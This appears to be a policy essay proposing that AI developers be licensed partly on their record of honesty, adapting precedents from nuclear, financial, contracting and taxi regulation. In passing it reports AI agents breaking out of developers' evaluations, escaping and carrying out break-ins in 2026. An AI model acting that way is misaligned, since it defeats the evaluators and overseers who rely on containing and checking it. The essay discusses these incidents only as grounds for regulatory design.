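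Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules instead to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. This would suit the problems of 2026 better than a test of each finished model, because the agents broke out of the developers' own evaluations. But a spending threshold could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act would not solve this, because it also uses a computing threshold to determine which models it covers.

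A law can also regulate a company without judging its character. Annual spending can be used to identify companies big enough to regulate, but it doesn't measure their honesty. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules should require. They cite financial services as a field where the law commonly regulates companies, and American banking law includes a character test. Before the Federal Reserve lets a company acquire a bank, it must consider the "competence, experience, and integrity" of the company's officers, directors and main shareholders.

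Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also drew on finance in 2026 when he proposed an industry standards body for AI. The natural comparison is FINRA, which registers American brokers. FINRA sets standards and also considers whether regulators have acted against a firm or its staff before admitting the firm as a member. An AI body that copied only the standards would omit this check on character.

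### Cost, entry and capture

Critics of licensing worry that the cost of compliance would keep new companies out. The bills address this mainly by exempting small developers. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that it covers only a handful of companies. Annual audits are required only of companies that spend $1 billion on AI, which can probably afford them. Delay may harm developers more than fees, since a few months' wait for approval could make a model obsolete.

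Governments would also need enough expert staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so a staff shortage would favour the companies. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, the same shortage could delay careful and careless developers alike.

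Using private verifiers would ease the shortage. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also argues for licensing them because nobody yet knows how much testing makes a model safe, and a paid profession would develop the science faster. But under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose its own verifier, much as GPU chose the outside directors who were supposed to watch its reactor. A verifier would therefore have a reason to be lenient, to keep its client. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules, access to unredacted records and a yearly government report on whether the verifiers are independent. It could go further by letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers to developers.

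Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a harder problem. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and critics of licensing suspect that established companies want rules their rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's bill suggests that companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules. The companies that know most about AI will help write the law, and the government cannot easily do without their expertise.

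ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026 that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The groups cited the industry's record as a reason to regulate every leading developer, but did not ask for stricter treatment of those with the worst records. That avoids giving officials discretion to favour one company over another, but apart from any fines, a developer that repeatedly misled the government would face the same conditions for its next model as one that had always told the truth.

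## How a regulator could judge an AI developer's record

No AI law tells regulators how to judge a developer's character, but other fields have written tests that regulators could adapt. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses many British financial firms, publishes criteria for deciding whether a firm is "fit and proper". Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 9* (2026), US officials deciding whether the government may buy from a company consider its money, skills, past performance and "record of integrity and business ethics". An official who lacks clear evidence that the company is responsible must find that it is not. An AI regulator would need stronger grounds to refuse a licence than a contracting officer needs to refuse a contract, because a company that loses government work can still sell to everyone else.

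### Which acts are relevant

The regulator should publish a list of relevant conduct before it has a particular company in mind, because officials can turn a vague standard against a company they dislike, as the ABC dispute suggests. The FCA Handbook's *COND 2.5 Suitability* includes such a list for firms, covering past breaches, criminal convictions, licences that other bodies have refused or withdrawn, and openness with every regulator. The FCA also considers how a firm has answered its requests for information. Under that criterion, Cruise's first answer to the DMV's request for the full crash video would have counted against the company.

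The FCA can also count breaches of industry codes against a firm, taking into account the code's status and whether the firm "flouted or ignored" it. This is a useful precedent for AI safety commitments, most of which had no legal force when developers made them. A regulator that followed it would judge a developer that disregarded a promise much more harshly than one that tried to keep it but published a report a few weeks late.

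An AI regulator's list could be short:

- the accuracy and completeness of what the developer tells regulators, auditors and the public about its models and incidents;
- whether it keeps its safety commitments, and whether it announces a revision before it stops complying;
- how it tests, secures and monitors its models;
- how it treats employees who raise safety concerns;
- its compliance with AI laws, at home and abroad.

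The list should exclude executives' political opinions, models' lawful political answers, and commercial disputes with the government. The FCA Handbook's guidance on individuals, *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, contains similar limits. People can generally express controversial views on social media without putting their fitness in doubt, and a "remote or speculative risk" that someone's private behaviour will lead to a breach at work is not enough to count against them.

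A new developer has no record to judge. American contracting officers normally may not judge a company favourably or unfavourably only because it lacks relevant experience. Under the same rule, an AI regulator would have to judge a newcomer on its staff, plans and tests, and could not treat the fact that it had broken no promises as proof of honesty.

### Who may bring evidence

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has misled its regulator. A dispute about the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia shows how much an employee can contribute and how easily a legal procedure can waste that contribution.

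On March 20, 1990, a reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant lost outside power, and its only available emergency diesel generator failed. Georgia Power, which ran the plant, then gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inaccurate counts of how often the generator had started, including in a presentation seeking permission to restart the reactor. Allen Mosbaugh, a manager at the plant, had been secretly recording conversations there. He gave NRC investigators 277 tapes, according to the *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1995).

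In 1992 Georgia Power sought to transfer operation of the Vogtle nuclear plant to a sister company, Southern Nuclear, which would have largely the same executives. Mosbaugh and Marvin Hobby, another former employee, asked to intervene, arguing that Southern Nuclear lacked the character to run a reactor. In *Georgia Power Company, et al* (1993), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board admitted Mosbaugh because he owned a house 35 miles from the plant and lived there for about a week each month, so an accident could harm him. The board turned Hobby away because he had no comparable stake.

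Georgia Power and the NRC staff had also opposed Mosbaugh, arguing that any unfit managers were already running Vogtle, so refusing the transfer would not remove them. The board answered that a transfer must meet the NRC's character requirements even if the existing operator has the same defect. It said it might refuse the transfer or require changes in Southern Nuclear's structure and personnel.

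The board never ruled on the diesel statements. After hearings that filled more than 12,500 pages of transcript, Mosbaugh and Georgia Power settled and asked the board to close the case without findings, which it did in August 1996. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1997) answered an earlier petition by Mosbaugh and another employee. Georgia Power had paid a $200,000 penalty for the inaccurate information, and the Secretary of Labor had found that it unlawfully dismissed both men for raising safety concerns. The NRC staff nevertheless concluded that neither Georgia Power nor the proposed new operator lacked the character to hold a licence. They allowed the transfer, on condition that the NRC receive 60 days' notice before the Vogtle plant's former general manager returned to a line-management job there.

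The staff may have been right, but nobody independent of the NRC staff and the company ever decided whether the executives had lied. An AI regulator could avoid this by issuing findings once it has heard the evidence, even if the complainant has settled. It should also drop the test of distance, which makes little sense for software that can cause harm anywhere. It could instead adapt the broadcasting rule and admit anyone who swears to first-hand knowledge of conduct on the published list. Employees, auditors and victims of an incident would often qualify, but rivals seldom would.

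### What standard of proof applies

American contracting rules require more evidence for a lasting exclusion than for a temporary one. An official can suspend a company on "adequate evidence" during an investigation, but for no more than 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun. Debarment, the longer exclusion, requires a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. Some court settlements count as civil judgments, so a company cannot always avoid a finding by settling.

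The rules also give a company 30 days to answer a proposal to debar it. If the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, it can call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses, unless a court has already decided the matter. If no such dispute remains, the official must normally decide within 45 days after the record closes. Similar deadlines would have helped ABC, which faced a review with no clear end.

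An AI regulator could adopt the same two levels of proof. Adequate evidence would justify a short halt after a dangerous incident, as it did with Cruise. To refuse a licence for dishonesty, the regulator should have to show that the dishonesty probably happened. As in nuclear licensing, the developer would still bear the general burden of proving that it is competent and has reliable controls.

A regulator needs a separate rule for intent. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring licensees to give it information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, whatever their intent. It reserved the term "material false statement" for cases with some element of intent, including careless disregard (recklessness or indifference to the consequences). Its earlier rule had not separated honest mistakes from lies. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that miscounted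 its incidents would have to correct the count, but the error would bear on its character only if someone had meant to mislead or had not cared whether the count was right.

The Vogtle board also investigated intent by telling Georgia Power's witnesses to state when they first suspected that a statement was false, what they did to find out, and what responsibility they bore for failing to correct it. The witnesses generally could not listen to each other's testimony. A regulator could usefully ask OpenAI's staff the same questions, because it is still unclear what they knew about the agents' messages in July 2026.

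### Whose conduct counts as the company's

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an official may treat an employee's serious misconduct as the company's if the employee was doing the company's work, or if the company knew of the misconduct and accepted it. Taking the benefits of the misconduct counts as evidence of acceptance. This rule is broader than the one applied at Three Mile Island, where the commissioners excused executives who had not known about the falsified tests. If an AI engineer deleted a bad test result so that a model could go on sale on time, the company would gain from the sale, so its managers could not avoid responsibility by never asking about the test.

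A company can be responsible for an act that shows little about its character, so the official must also consider how senior the wrongdoers were, whether managers tolerated the conduct and how far it had spread. A deletion by one engineer that another discovers and reports is weak evidence that the company is dishonest, but the same deletion is much stronger evidence if the head of research ordered it. A developer should also be held responsible for false statements in reports that its AI agents write, since it chose to submit those reports.

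A large AI developer may belong to a larger group of companies. Contracting officers normally judge a company separately from its affiliates, but must consider an affiliate's record if it casts doubt on the company's reliability. A regulator judging an AI developer could usually ignore a parent's dispute over advertising, but not a parent's habit of overruling safety staff. The definition of an affiliate can include a new company formed after a debarment with the same managers or owners, so a debarred company cannot escape its record by re-forming under a new name.

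### How to credit remediation

A contracting official who is considering debarment has a list of 17 factors to weigh, many of them about remediation, including whether the company reported the misconduct promptly, investigated it fully, shared the results and disciplined those responsible. The company also gets credit for controls that it had at the time of the misconduct or adopted before any government investigation. This partly addresses the problem at South Texas and Three Mile Island, where the operators made most of their reforms under threat.

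The official also considers whether managers understand how serious the misconduct was. The FCA Handbook counts an individual's "remorse and insight". Both are reasonable to look for, but a well-advised executive can fake them convincingly. An AI regulator should give more credit for changes it can test. If a developer says a new monitor would have caught its last incident, the regulator can check the claim by replaying the incident.

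How much credit a developer gets for replacing its managers should depend on what else has changed. The contracting rules let an official shorten a debarment after a genuine change of ownership or management, but do not require it. An AI regulator could ask the new managers for an example of a release they had delayed or a problem they had reported to the company's disadvantage.

### A worked example

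In this invented example, a regulator initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that a developer would withhold bad test results.

The regulator then learns that the developer left a failed test out of a report. Suppose that 8 of the 20 withholders would do this, and that 8 of the other 80 developers would do it through carelessness. Withholders are then four times as likely to make the omission (40 per cent compared with 10 per cent). Half of the 16 developers that would make it are withholders, so the chance that this developer is a withholder rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

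The developer responds by giving the regulator direct access to its test records. Suppose that 2 of the 8 remaining withholders would do this, compared with 6 of the 8 careless developers. A withholder is then a third as likely as a careless developer to give access, so the chance that this developer is a withholder falls to 25 per cent.

| What the regulator knows | Withholders | Others | Chance that the developer is a withholder |
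|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| It omitted a failed test | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| It then opened its test records | 2 | 6 | 25% |

This is Bayes' rule, which is simpler to apply with odds. The odds start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by four makes them 1 to 1, and dividing by three makes them 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

Good remediation has offset most of the omission's effect, leaving the developer slightly worse off than it began. Weaker remediation would offset less. If the developer opened its records only because it was about to lose its licence, a withholder might be two-thirds as likely as an honest company to do the same, and the chance that the developer is a withholder would fall only from 50 to 40 per cent. If it published an apology that any company would publish, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

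The regulator would make a serious error if it counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a newspaper and an auditor both describe the omission. If the regulator treated their reports as two omissions and multiplied by four again, it would reach 80 per cent without having learned anything new.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If the regulator started at 5 per cent, the same evidence would take it to about 17 per cent and then about 7 per cent. In practice these numbers would all be guesses, so the regulator should not publish a score. The method is still useful because it requires officials to say how much more likely an act would be from a dishonest company than from a careless one. If they cannot give a reason for thinking it more likely, the act should not count as evidence of dishonesty.

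### Why the more open company can look worse

The example assumes the regulator sees the same kind of evidence from every developer. In practice, much of it comes from the developers' own reports. Suppose Company A has 10 incidents in a year and reports 8, while Company B has 20 and reports 4. A regulator that counts reports would judge A's record to be twice as bad as B's, although A had half as many incidents and was far more open about them.

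An outside audit can correct this. Suppose auditors search a random sample of each company's records, without knowing what it has reported, and find five incidents at each. Company A had reported four of its five, and Company B had reported one of its five. The auditors would estimate that A reports about 80 per cent of its incidents and B about 20 per cent. They could then divide each company's number of reports by its reporting rate to estimate how many incidents it had in total.

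| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 8 | 4 |
| Incidents found by the auditors | 5 | 5 |
| Of those, already reported | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated share reported | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated total | 10 | 20 |

Five incidents are too few for a reliable estimate. If the auditors had happened to find two of B's reported incidents, they would have estimated its total at 10, the same as A's. The method also fails if the auditors mostly find the obvious incidents that companies already report, because it misses the hidden ones. Auditors therefore need large samples and access to raw records, not a selection made by the developer. They should also allow for the number of agents each company runs.

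The regulator must also make it worthwhile to report incidents. If it discovered one in five concealed incidents and fined the company $10 million for each one discovered, concealing an incident would cost the company $2 million on average. A fine of more than $2 million for a reported incident would therefore give the company a reason to conceal it. If audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the regulator could fine the company up to $5 million for a reported incident without discouraging reports.

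A regulator that gives a developer credit for reporting should not extend that credit to competence, because a developer that promptly reports ten similar escapes by its agents has still failed nine times to fix a known problem. The contracting rules also let the government debar a company if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes connected with a contract.

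### Which sanction follows

In the worked example, the regulator's decision should depend on the costs of each option as well as on the 25 per cent chance of withholding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that licensing a withholder without further checks would cause $100 million of harm on average, and that repeating the developer's tests would cost $5 million and prevent the harm. Repeating the tests would be worthwhile if the chance of withholding was above 5 per cent. If refusing the licence cost society $80 million, refusal would be worthwhile only above 80 per cent. At 25 per cent, the regulator should repeat the tests and grant the licence.

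If the harm were $1 billion, refusal would be better than doing nothing even at 25 per cent, but still worse than repeating the tests, as long as the tests worked. Refusal therefore makes most sense when the regulator can no longer check, for example because the developer has destroyed records or lied to the people testing its models.

Uber's history in London shows how sanctions between a warning and a permanent refusal can work. Uber needs a licence from Transport for London (TfL), which must be satisfied that the company is fit and proper. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) describes the first dispute, in which TfL refused to renew the licence in September 2017. TfL said that Uber had misled it about how the company took bookings, had software that could be used to evade regulators, and had shown a lack of responsibility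 on public safety.

Uber appealed, and by the hearing in June 2018 it accepted that the refusal had been justified. The Chief Magistrate found that the company had since changed its governance and become fit to hold a licence. She granted a 15-month licence instead of the usual maximum of five years, so that TfL could test the changes. An agreed condition required independent checks on Uber's procedures.

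A taxi drivers' group argued that Uber's short licence was a probationary one for a company that had not yet proved its fitness. Burnett and Supperstone disagreed. They found that the magistrate had judged Uber fit before she chose the length of the licence, and everyone in the case agreed that a short licence did not allow her to apply a lower standard. An AI regulator under a similar law could not use a short licence to avoid deciding whether a developer was honest.

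Uber had serious failures during the 15 months. A flaw in its app let 24 people make 14,788 trips using other drivers' accounts. In September 2019, TfL granted a licence for only two months while it sought more information (Transport for London, *Uber London Limited licensing decision*, 2019). In November it refused to grant another licence, acknowledging improvements in Uber's culture and leadership but finding a "pattern of failures" (Transport for London, *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper to hold*, 2019).

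Uber won again on appeal in *Uber London Limited and Transport for London* (2020), though Westminster Magistrates' Court criticised how it had reported the fraud. Its notices were incomplete and wrongly suggested that it had solved the problem. The judge attributed this to "misplaced optimism" and found no concealment. Breaches had fallen from 55 in one quarter of 2018 to 4 in a quarter of 2020. Some of the data came from Uber's own reports, which TfL had found inaccurate in places. But TfL's consultants had checked an audit that Uber commissioned, and they agreed that its systems had improved. The judge said that fitness did not require perfection and granted an 18-month licence.

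Transport for London granted Uber a 30-month licence in 2022 (Engadget, *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license*, 2022) and another in 2024 (TaxiPoint, *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027*, 2024). The length of each licence broadly followed the regulator's confidence in the company.

Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, emphasised that Uber had committed many breaches during the licence that was supposed to test it. They had represented London taxi drivers against Uber, but their point is fair. The courts judged Uber's fitness as it stood on the day of each hearing, so the company could use the months before an appeal to repair its record while it kept carrying passengers. A company that fails during a trial licence should have to produce stronger evidence the next time. Even so, the short licences gave TfL information about how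 Uber behaved after it had promised to reform. The South Texas board had to make its main finding on character before it had much information of that kind.

A frontier AI developer could face a similar series of sanctions:

- A developer with a sound record would get a full-length licence, with random checks.
- One that had filed careless or incomplete reports would get a shorter licence, and the regulator would repeat more of its tests.
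- One that had misled the regulator would have to accept a monitor inside the company and remove the responsible managers from safety decisions. It could keep its existing models in use but could not train or release a more capable one until the regulator was satisfied.
- One that kept deceiving the regulator, or prevented it from checking, would lose its licence.

The intermediate steps would also suit an industry that changes a lot in a year. A licence could expire after 12 months or when the developer starts training a much more capable model, whichever comes first.

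### Financial qualification under investor pressure

Like the owner of a nuclear plant, a government contractor must have adequate funds or be able to get them. To prove that it can get them, it normally shows a firm commitment that will be in place when it receives the contract. An AI developer could have to show that it can pay for testing, security and monitoring for as long as its models are in use. It would also need a plan for bankruptcy, because somebody would have to guard or delete its models' weights, which creditors might otherwise sell. The developer could pay for this in advance through a fund like the one for decommissioning the Seabrook nuclear plant.

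Commercial pressure may be a bigger problem than insolvency. A developer with billions of dollars from investors would pass a solvency test but could still be under great pressure to release its next model before a rival. GPU was under similar pressure to restart its reactor. A regulator should therefore ask what the developer's money depends on. Investors might have agreed to make a payment only after a release, executives' bonuses might depend on sales, or the developer might be able to afford a chip contract only if the model launches on time.

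The developer could disclose such terms to the regulator in confidence. It could also set aside a fixed amount of computing power for safety work, measured in chip-hours and reported every quarter, which would avoid a dispute like the one over what OpenAI's 20 per cent meant. A safety committee with power to delay a release would help, if investors and the chief executive could not dismiss its members for using that power.

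There is little evidence that reviewing a developer's finances would make AI safer, and the benefits of financial review are doubtful even in nuclear power. All companies face commercial pressure, and requiring large reserves would favour the richest ones. Financing terms are a poor reason to refuse a licence, but they help a regulator decide when to inspect. For example, if a developer will receive a large payment for releasing a model in March, the regulator should look closely at the test results from February.

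### A good record does not show that a new model is safe

An honest developer can build a dangerous model without knowing it. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the 2026 break-ins, so even a candid report based on them would have been wrong about the risk.

A history of safe releases is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each new model had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, a developer would still have about a 35 per cent chance of releasing ten in a row without one. The eleventh model may also have abilities that none of the earlier ones had, so the old results may not apply to it.

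The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* explains that federal contracting rules treat responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, and price and qualifications as attributes of its offer. The government can also require "first article" testing, in which it approves an initial example of a product before the contractor supplies the rest. It may waive this test for a contractor that has already supplied identical or similar goods. A more capable AI model is not similar enough to its predecessor to justify a waiver.

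If a developer has a good record, the regulator can reasonably repeat less of the developer's own testing, but it should not reduce the tests that every new model has to pass, particularly those for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

### The cost of refusing one of very few developers

A leading AI developer would be harder to replace than RKO was in Boston, where rivals could take over its channel. If a regulator revoked the developer's licence, customers would lose a service they had built their work around, and the remaining developers would gain market power. Its researchers might move to a less careful company or a country with weaker rules, where the regulator could no longer see their work.

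A regulator that would never refuse a licence has little power over a developer that expects to survive any scandal. The developer could treat fines as a business expense and agree to conditions without taking them seriously. The regulator therefore needs a sanction severe enough to matter to the developer, but not so severe that the regulator would be unwilling to use it.

Under the contracting rules, a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Agencies can let a debarred company finish its existing contracts, but normally cannot give it new work. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep selling models that had passed independent tests while barring it from developing more capable ones. Customers would keep their service, and the developer would have a strong reason to reform because it would fall further behind its rivals each month. If the existing models were dangerous,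 the regulator would have to suspend them, as California suspended Cruise's permits, even though customers would lose their service.

The government can also give new work to a debarred company, but the head of the agency must state the "compelling reasons" in writing. If an AI regulator concludes that a developer is unfit but that the country cannot do without it, the regulator should have to publish that conclusion, give the developer a short licence with strict conditions, and explain what would have to change before the next one. Otherwise, the public could not tell whether the developer had kept its licence because it was indispensable or because it had friends in government.
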